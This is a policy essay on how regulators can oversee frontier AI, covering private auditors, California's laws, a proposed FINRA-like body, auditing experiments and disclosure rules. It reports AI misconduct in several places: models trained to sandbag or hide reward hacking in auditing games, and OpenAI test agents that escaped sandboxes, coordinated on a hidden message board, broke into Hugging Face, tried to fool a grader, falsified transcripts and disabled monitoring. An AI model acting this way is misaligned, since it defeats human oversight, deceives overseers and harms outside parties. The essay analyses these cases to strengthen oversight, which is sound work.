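A drug company has to show in controlled trials that a medicine works and is safe enough, but not how it works. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades while researchers argued about how it relieves pain. Aircraft makers also rely partly on tests of behaviour, such as bending a wing until it carries 150% of the greatest load they expect in service. Engineers understand a wing far better than anyone understands a large AI model, so medicine is the closer comparison.

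The same approach can work for AI. Suppose an evaluator randomly samples 3,000 of the dangerous requests that users make, and the model refuses every one. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests, without knowing why it refuses.

The comparison has limits. If users make a million dangerous requests a year, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost 1,000 failures. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A medicine also has a fixed formula and a list of approved uses, whereas developers update their models and customers keep finding new tasks for them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) points out that engineers cannot test a general-purpose model in every use people will find for it.

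Medicines regulators face a milder form of this problem. Trials with a few thousand patients can miss rare side effects, so companies must report those that appear after approval. If nobody can predict a model's failures from its design, regulators have more reason to require developers to report failures promptly. Auditors can also check many things without understanding the model's internal workings, such as whether the developer's monitoring system was switched on. Opacity is therefore a good reason to rely less on any single test and to keep monitoring models after release, but it doesn't show that disclosure and audits are useless.

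The two arguments for collecting less also conflict. If officials could never establish what an AI system had done, they could not win a case under existing law either, so use-based regulation can work only if the second argument is wrong.

### Private regulators that compete

If oversight is going to move to private bodies anyway, governments could set the terms. One proposal would create a market of licensed private regulators. California has passed laws on AI auditors, and the head of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body like the one that polices US stockbrokers.

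| Scheme | Who examines developers | What reaches officials | Who pays | What officials must still find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Licensed private regulators | Evidence that each regulator achieves the results the government set | Developers, which must hire one | Whether the models a regulator approves are safe |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors that developers may choose to hire | Auditors' methods, funding and qualifications | Developers pay auditors, which pay registration fees | Whether the audits find real problems |
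| Industry-funded standards body | The body's own testers, with federal help on national security | Not yet settled | Mostly developers | Whether the tests are hard enough and the body applies them fairly |

Hadfield wrote the first proposal with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and they published an early version in 2019. They argue that legislatures lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that the industry bodies that do have it don't answer to voters. Under their plan, the government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators would work out how to achieve it. These regulators could write rules, monitor companies, collect fines or build new monitoring technology. Each developer would have to hire one of them but could switch to another. Since every regulator would need to meet the government's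 standard to keep its licence, they would compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts would license a company only if its work justified high confidence that the best available attacks could not make a model help someone produce certain toxins. The panel would decide what "high confidence" meant and revise its standard as it evaluated the companies' work.

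Some standards are easier to express as numbers. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and to refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. They add that nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of AI systems.

The scheme works best where officials can count failures. In banking, they could examine a random sample of transactions from the banks that a private regulator covers and see how many involved money laundering. They have no such count for biological weapons. A careless regulator could operate for years without a biological attack, and the first sign of its failure might be a disaster. To learn whether the regulator had missed anything, officials would themselves have to attack the models it approved, which requires much of the expertise that the government hoped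 to get from the market.

The market could also be very small. With eight frontier developers and four private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it about half its income. A regulator in that position might hesitate to fail a client's model. Hadfield and Clark want governments to make sure each field can support several regulators, perhaps by limiting each regulator's market share, but a limit would not create more developers. Private regulators that also worked for banks and hospitals, or in several countries, would depend less on any one client.

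### California's verifiers and auditors

California has started by regulating AI auditors, through two laws Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates an official designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop the criteria by January 2028, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

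Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a voluntary framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version that would have created a state commission on AI safety and provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard", but the enacted text contains neither.

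Developers may still want an audit in case someone sues them. Under SB 813, a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not decide the case. The wording refers to whether an audit was performed rather than to its result, so a developer might try to get credit for an audit that went badly.

Officials will learn much more about the auditors than about the developers. Each designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on changes to its governance or funding that are relevant to its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details. SB 813 does not require it to report what it found at any developer, and under AB 1405 the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The agency can investigate auditors for misconduct, but it may struggle to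 notice a poor audit if it has never read the report. To judge whether the methods work, it would need to repeat some audits or compare old reports with later accidents.

The laws also address conflicts of interest. A designated organisation can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. An auditor may not accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have banned this for 12 months after the audit, giving the auditor less reason to please a future employer.

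Overseeing auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The spending may be worthwhile if it prepares enough competent auditors for a later mandate like the one Illinois already has. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that more rules are likely to follow and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

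### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that US brokerage firms fund and the SEC oversees. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and industry would provide most of the money for staff and computing power.

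Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would initially consult developers about the tests, then write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update them perhaps every three months, and could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

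A model would count as frontier if it scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks, even if training it took little computing power. But no one would know whether the rules applied to a model until someone ran the benchmarks on it, so the body would need a way to find models that developers had not submitted.

Competition gives developers a reason to want such a body. A company that spends an extra month on safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* suggests that a self-regulator under government supervision could require every developer to undergo expert red-teaming before release, so that no company would fall behind by doing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

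FINRA's record is less encouraging. Kahn reports that in the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, used public information to find at least 13 that deserved the label. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but opposes using them as a substitute for public oversight.

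*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes keeping the industry's money away from the people who define "safe" and letting developers pay for shared testing equipment instead. Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, so that none could quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The paper also points out that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, a problem FINRA has never had on this scale. Because models change so often, the paper proposes that the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result.

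Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body operating before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The administration considered the idea that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and later circulated a draft executive order. The order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, and in September the White House chose the voluntary accord.

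Under the plan the administration was considering, the SEC would have overseen the new body. Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and supervise them. The SEC can judge whether FINRA is too lenient because SEC staff understand brokerages and can examine them directly. To do the same for AI, the SEC would need people who can tell a demanding biological weapons test from an easy one, and the right to test models the new body had approved.

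## Whether outside access finds what developers do not report

Inspection costs more than disclosure and creates new security risks, so the case for it depends on whether outsiders find things that developers would not have reported. Ordinary audits cannot settle this, because when an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, nobody knows whether the model was sound or the auditor missed something. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a model and asking people to look for it without telling them what it is.

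### Looking for a flaw that someone has hidden

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model sought high scores by exploiting flaws in its scoring system, which is known as reward hacking, and they trained it to conceal this aim. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). But the game did not include models that were made to look suspicious but had no hidden aim, so it could not show how often auditors would wrongly accuse a developer.

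*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test set by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. Regulators should worry about this because a model that hid its skill at cyberattacks could go on sale with weak safeguards.

One team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each scored at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, which showed that it still had the ability. The other three had no such training, but the team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of about the same size then had to work out which models had been trained to do badly, and on which tests.

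The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple programs that check a model's internal computations for signs of deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and flagging all three sound ones. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and finished with two correct, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

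A real inspection could fail for the same reasons. The first team had trained its sandbagging models to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked like genuine errors. The probes pointed to one of these models, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors could not tell which signals to trust. Reading transcripts and varying prompts had mostly worked in a practice game, where the first team made only a token effort to hide anything.

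One method, training on a single correct answer to a test question, brought both sandbagging models to their full ability. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was a poor way to prove sandbagging. But an official deciding on safeguards mainly needs to know what a model could do for a determined attacker, and can learn that without proving sandbagging.

This method requires permission to train the model, which black-box access does not include. Evaluators would also need a correct example from the same kind of test, because training on examples from other tests did not work. For some biological weapons tasks, very few people could write such an example, and keeping it would be dangerous.

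Taylor and colleagues used only ten models across both games and one team of auditors, so a score of two out of five is weak evidence of how often auditors fail. They also trained the models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that began sandbagging by accident could be easier to catch, especially if it wrote down its reasons.

### Whether it helps to see inside the model

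*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need deeper access to models. The sandbagging game supports this, because training the models revealed capabilities that prompting had not. It doesn't show that auditors also need to examine a model's internal computations.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by comparing many tools on the same models. They planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing off rigged answers to impossible coding problems as real solutions. For each behaviour they trained four models, two on examples of the behaviour and two on documents describing it. One model in each pair was trained harder than the other not to confess.

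An AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success. This standard is generous, because an official would find it hard to act on ten guesses.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. It did best with black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, succeeding in 51.6% to 58% of runs. White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with the tougher training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with conversation alone.

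Extra access sometimes misled the agent. One white-box tool altered a model's computations to make its answers more honest, but the altered models' answers often described faults the models did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. It also misread good evidence. When it investigated a model that rigged its coding answers, a tool for finding concepts inside the model pointed to competitive programming. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

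The best black-box tools still required more than an ordinary chat account. They let the agent write the beginning of the model's reply, for example, or make the model write the user's side of the conversation. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. But when the agent made the models write users' messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A regulator could ask for this kind of access without holding the model's weights, which could be stolen.

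These results do not show that inspectors can do without weights. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a skilled person might make better use of the white-box tools. The main results also come from versions of a single base model. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in keeping its weights private, although they released their models and agent so that others can repeat the comparison. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either type beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Casper and colleagues seem to have been right that black-box access is not enough, but these experiments give little reason to think that adding the weights would be enough.

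### Recognised tests and misleading scores

Using an independent evaluator does not solve the problem of models recognising tests, because the evaluator's scenarios can look as artificial as the developer's. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which frontier models behaved differently when they were being evaluated.

A model's chain of thought may show that it has noticed it is being tested. But a model can learn to underperform without reasoning about it, as the models in the sandbagging game did. Logs of a model's everyday work inside the company largely avoid this problem, so outsiders have good reason to ask for them.

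A score can also mislead anyone who does not know how the test is scored. ExploitGym is a set of cybersecurity tasks in which a model must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way, so a model that followed the rules could score at most about 60–70%.

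In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked out how to calculate the flags in a hacking test without breaking into anything. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's scoring apparently did not check how the agents had obtained the flags. So the agents could have submitted them and received full marks. The score alone would have led a regulator to overestimate the models' hacking skill, but a regulator could have seen the cheating by reading the transcripts.

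The agents kept looking for another way to cheat because they expected an automatic grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. No such grader existed, but their attempts to fool it led them to attack another company.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around these limits through flaws in a shared internal service that supplied them with software. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

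| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training use the shared service to leave notes for one another and reach the internet | One OpenAI team sees some of this |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator control of the service | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the agents' message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy use by the agents crashes the service | OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the service and restarts the tests; the leaders of its incident response do not recognise the importance of the message board |
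| July 8–13 | Agents set up a new message board, reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts the intruders out; OpenAI does not know that its agents are responsible |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Hugging Face does not know whose agents they were; OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19–20 | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies connect their investigations |
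| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | The public learns who was responsible |

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack without learning which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had the missing evidence but did not look for a connection to the attack until its own systems set off an alert.

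OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, so a duty to report known break-ins at other companies would not have produced an earlier warning. But OpenAI knew in June that agents being tested had built a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

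On June 27, the on-call staff had the alert and let the test continue. An evaluator inside the company might have pressed for it to stop, but access would have helped only if the evaluator had judged the same evidence differently. An independent evaluator would at least have had less reason to keep the tests on schedule.

### What the outside investigators could see

After the incident, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mainly about which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. They also interviewed nine researchers.

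The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. To see how much was still missing, they took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time they could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them.

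They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers, so storing the answers more securely would not have removed their reason to attack.

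The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false records of the commands an agent had run or their results. All the cases they found were small trials. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and a report based on that visit would have missed the falsification. The investigators made this important discovery through wider access to records, and they did not need the model weights.

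The voluntary arrangement also left large gaps. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the events in May and the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and how the behaviour had developed in training. The missed warnings became public through OpenAI's own report instead. This supports disclosure, although OpenAI published the report after the incident had attracted wide attention.

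The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again. They could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems themselves. By July 19, agents had gained enough control over the shared service to alter the message board, which OpenAI did not copy until July 20. METR thinks agents probably did not change the record much, but cannot rule out that they did.

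Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the investigators to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted an agent's own account of what it was doing. METR noticed no deliberate lies but is not confident that it would have caught them. A public agency would face the same problem unless it had many more staff or a model that it trusted more.

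OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions it did not disclose removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation even more alarming than the attack. According to The Decoder, METR itself has called for much deeper access after such incidents. Investigators would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. They could then ask whether the incident was part of a pattern, which the agreement with OpenAI had excluded.

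### Why ordinary audits are harder

The investigators at OpenAI knew that an attack had taken place, when it had happened and which message board the agents had used. An auditor on a routine visit would not know any of this. The investigation is therefore not evidence that the same people would have found the message board in June, when it was one oddity among a large company's records. OpenAI was also unusually willing to help. A developer might share less in a routine audit, especially if it expected the auditor to find something embarrassing.

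Experiments with planted flaws do not show how well auditors would find real ones either. The AuditBench models learned their hidden behaviour in a short period of extra training, which can leave traces that make the behaviour easier to find. A flaw that developed throughout a model's training might be harder to find, though real flaws may be easier to find if nobody has trained the model to hide them.

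False alarms also matter more when most models are sound. Suppose that 5 in every 100 models have a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit catches 80% of the flawed models but wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. It would flag 4 of the 5 flawed models and 19 of the 95 sound ones, so only 4 of its 23 warnings, or about 17%, would be correct. An official who delayed every flagged release would usually be delaying a sound model.

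Nobody knows the real rates, and games with five models each are not enough to estimate them. For now, a warning from an audit is a better reason to demand more records and further tests than to block a release.

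## What disclosure rules have produced so far

Few outsiders have the access that METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, so officials mostly have to rely on developers' own documents. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so there is a little over a year of documents to judge. A document is useful to regulators if it helps them decide something, such as which company to question first or whether a developer has broken its own rules. By that standard the record is poor, because the documents contain few facts that anyone outside the company can check, although outsiders can now hold developers to the promises they have published.

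### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running comparison of developers' disclosures. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

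Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index. Six others, including Anthropic and xAI, did not, so the researchers searched public documents on their behalf with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into responding to the Index.

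Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a final average score of about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 2025 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several stricter. Two other changes are better evidence that transparency declined. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

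Training data and computing were among the weakest subjects.

| Subject | Average score | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies disclosed nothing about its size, languages or subject matter |
| Use of the model | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model |
| Computing | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing the final training run took |
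| How the company acquired its data | 31% | Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data |
| Risks | 32% | Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model |

The computing score matters most for the laws described earlier, because their coverage of models or companies depends partly on computing thresholds. The state laws set theirs at 10^26 operations, while the EU's heavier duties start at 10^25. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on computing. According to Wan and colleagues, the developers whose models used the most computing, by outside estimates, were the least open about it. An official could not have learned from these developers' public documents whether one of those models had crossed either threshold.

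IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, and disclosed that its model cost about $10 million. Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range of scores that companies choose how open to be, and that nothing about the industry forces them to be secretive. This is partly right, but a $10 million model is very cheap by frontier standards, and IBM has less to lose than OpenAI if a competitor copies its methods.

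The Index is also an imperfect guide to what regulators know. It covers only public information, so a company with a low score may have told officials more than it has published. A high score can also overstate what the public knows, because a company can earn a point by explaining that a supplier has the information or that a contract forbids publishing it. The models date from mid-2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the 2025 scores are best used as a baseline for measuring the effects of the new laws. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than others, but mostly on subjects such as usage policies, and they may have been more open to begin with.

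### SB 53's first test

Developers quickly produced documents under SB 53. Anthropic announced its framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* on December 19, 2025, almost two weeks before the law took effect. This framework is separate from the company's older, voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so an official has to work out which of the two contains a given promise.

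The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop models at that level from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release (Fortune, 2026).

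OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards are necessary only in narrower circumstances than the group had assumed. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

Disclosure partly worked in this case. A small group with no special access compared OpenAI's published promise with a published report and found an apparent mismatch within days. A regulator could have done the same at almost no cost. But the dispute then became about what OpenAI had meant by its own sentence. The company had written the rule, and it explained the rule in the same document that announced a model the rule might have held back. A court would find it hard to call the company's reading dishonest if the wording allows it.

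Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) anticipated part of this problem. It examined the statute, not the filings, and concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", without requiring proof that a developer can carry them out. An intention can still be useful to a regulator if it is precise. For example, a developer could write, "We will not release a model that scores above 50% on this test until two outside evaluators have approved the safeguards." Anyone who knew the score and whether the evaluators had approved the safeguards could tell whether the developer had kept to it.

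California has not settled how detailed developers' frameworks must be. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out the law, treats this as a choice the state still has to make, along with how to decide which incident reports need attention first. A framework written in general terms may satisfy the statute but leave officials nothing to enforce, and officials may overlook an important incident report if they have no way to prioritize them.

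A regulator also needs to keep dated copies of each framework. SB 53 requires developers to announce material changes, but an official with only the current version could not tell whether a developer had removed an earlier promise without announcing it. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure undisclosed changes.

### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test, because supporters of disclosure most want officials to hear about events like it. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, has called the omission a mistake.

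State attorneys general had to rely on journalists instead. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated August 4, quotes press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal controls, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once. The journalists got some of this information from people familiar with OpenAI's practices.

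Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted something similar in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), warning that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators had also amended the bill to remove contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

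California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on November 16 (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure sandboxes under robust monitoring. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first year.

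OpenAI disputes the state's account. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

When asked by the attorney general's office, OpenAI said it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The state alleges that the company otherwise answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The count of incidents is hard to use without the details that the state says OpenAI refused to give. "Loss of control" could describe an agent that opened a forbidden website or one that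 took over a server, and 80 incidents of the first kind would be much less alarming than five of the second.

Even so, the figure gives some idea of how many reports officials might have to triage. If each of the five to ten US frontier developers reported 80 such events, officials would receive 400 to 800 reports. Many of the events would probably be minor, but someone would have to read the reports to identify which ones.

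The lawsuit could also make developers less candid, because what they disclose voluntarily can become evidence in court. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites this report against the company, with good reason, but other developers' lawyers will have noticed. This strengthens the case for making such reports compulsory, since a company couldn't then avoid the legal risk by staying silent.

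OpenAI has asked California for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. All of OpenAI's large competitors would have to do the same monitoring. This would produce records of the events regulators need to know about, but officials would still need a rule requiring developers to report the results to them.

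### Documents that outsiders cannot judge

Nobody outside government can judge the quality of some of the most important filings. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of internal-use risk assessments, but these are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a summary contains detailed test results or only a paragraph of reassurance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

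Incident reports are confidential too. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Because the law covers so few developers, the office may have to leave out many details to keep them anonymous. For example, a summary that mentioned an attack on a model-sharing platform in July 2026 would identify OpenAI.

The same is true of most EU documentation, which goes to the AI Office. Unless the Office or the companies publish it, outsiders cannot tell whether the EU's more detailed requirements have produced better answers than California's. The record is also short, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

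California's early public summaries of training data are not encouraging. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted disclosures under AB 2013, the state's training-data law. OpenAI's short document includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data", meaning data produced by AI models. Google posted a single statement for its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It admits that the company may train on copyrighted material and consumer information, but a copyright owner would learn nothing from it about any particular work.

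The EU's template should produce less vague disclosures, because a developer that must list the top 10% of internet domains it copied cannot answer with one general sentence. A wrong list would be much harder to notice than a missing one, because only the developer has the dataset. Website owners could catch some errors by checking their own server records. If a developer's crawler, the program that copies web pages, had visited a site millions of times, the owner could reasonably ask why the list omitted it. The developer might have a good answer, since companies discard much of what they collect, but the regulator would at least have a specific question to ask.

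### A number that only Anthropic can produce

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings behind these figures.

Regulators have good reason to want this figure. It bears directly on how close AI is to automating the research that produces the next model, and Charnock and colleagues designed their questions about internal models partly for the confidential reports that developers must now file. But no outsider has a list of the work that Anthropic's researchers and models did in August. To check the figure, a regulator would need four things:

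- The task sample. Anthropic would have to show how it chose the tasks and how much weight it gave each one. Suppose that Claude leads 26 tasks that take an hour each and people lead 74 that take ten hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours.
- The rating rules. "Leads" could mean that Claude decided which experiment to run, or that it carried out a plan written by a person. The regulator would need the instructions given to the rating model, some borderline cases, and confirmation that Anthropic used the same rules and the same rating model in both months.
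- Human re-rating. People who cannot see the model's answers would rate a random sample of the same tasks. With 400 tasks, chance alone could move the result about 4 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell 26% from 1%, but not from 23%.
- The error rate in each direction, meaning how often the rating model gives Claude credit for work that a person led, and how often it does the reverse.

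The two kinds of error can largely cancel out in the total. Suppose the rating model labels 104 of the 400 tasks as led by Claude. Human reviewers reject 26 of those labels but find 15 other tasks that Claude did lead. The corrected total is 93, or about 23%, which is fairly close to the original 26%. But a quarter of the tasks on the original list would be wrong, and an official who used the list to find out whether Claude was leading work on safety systems could be badly misled.

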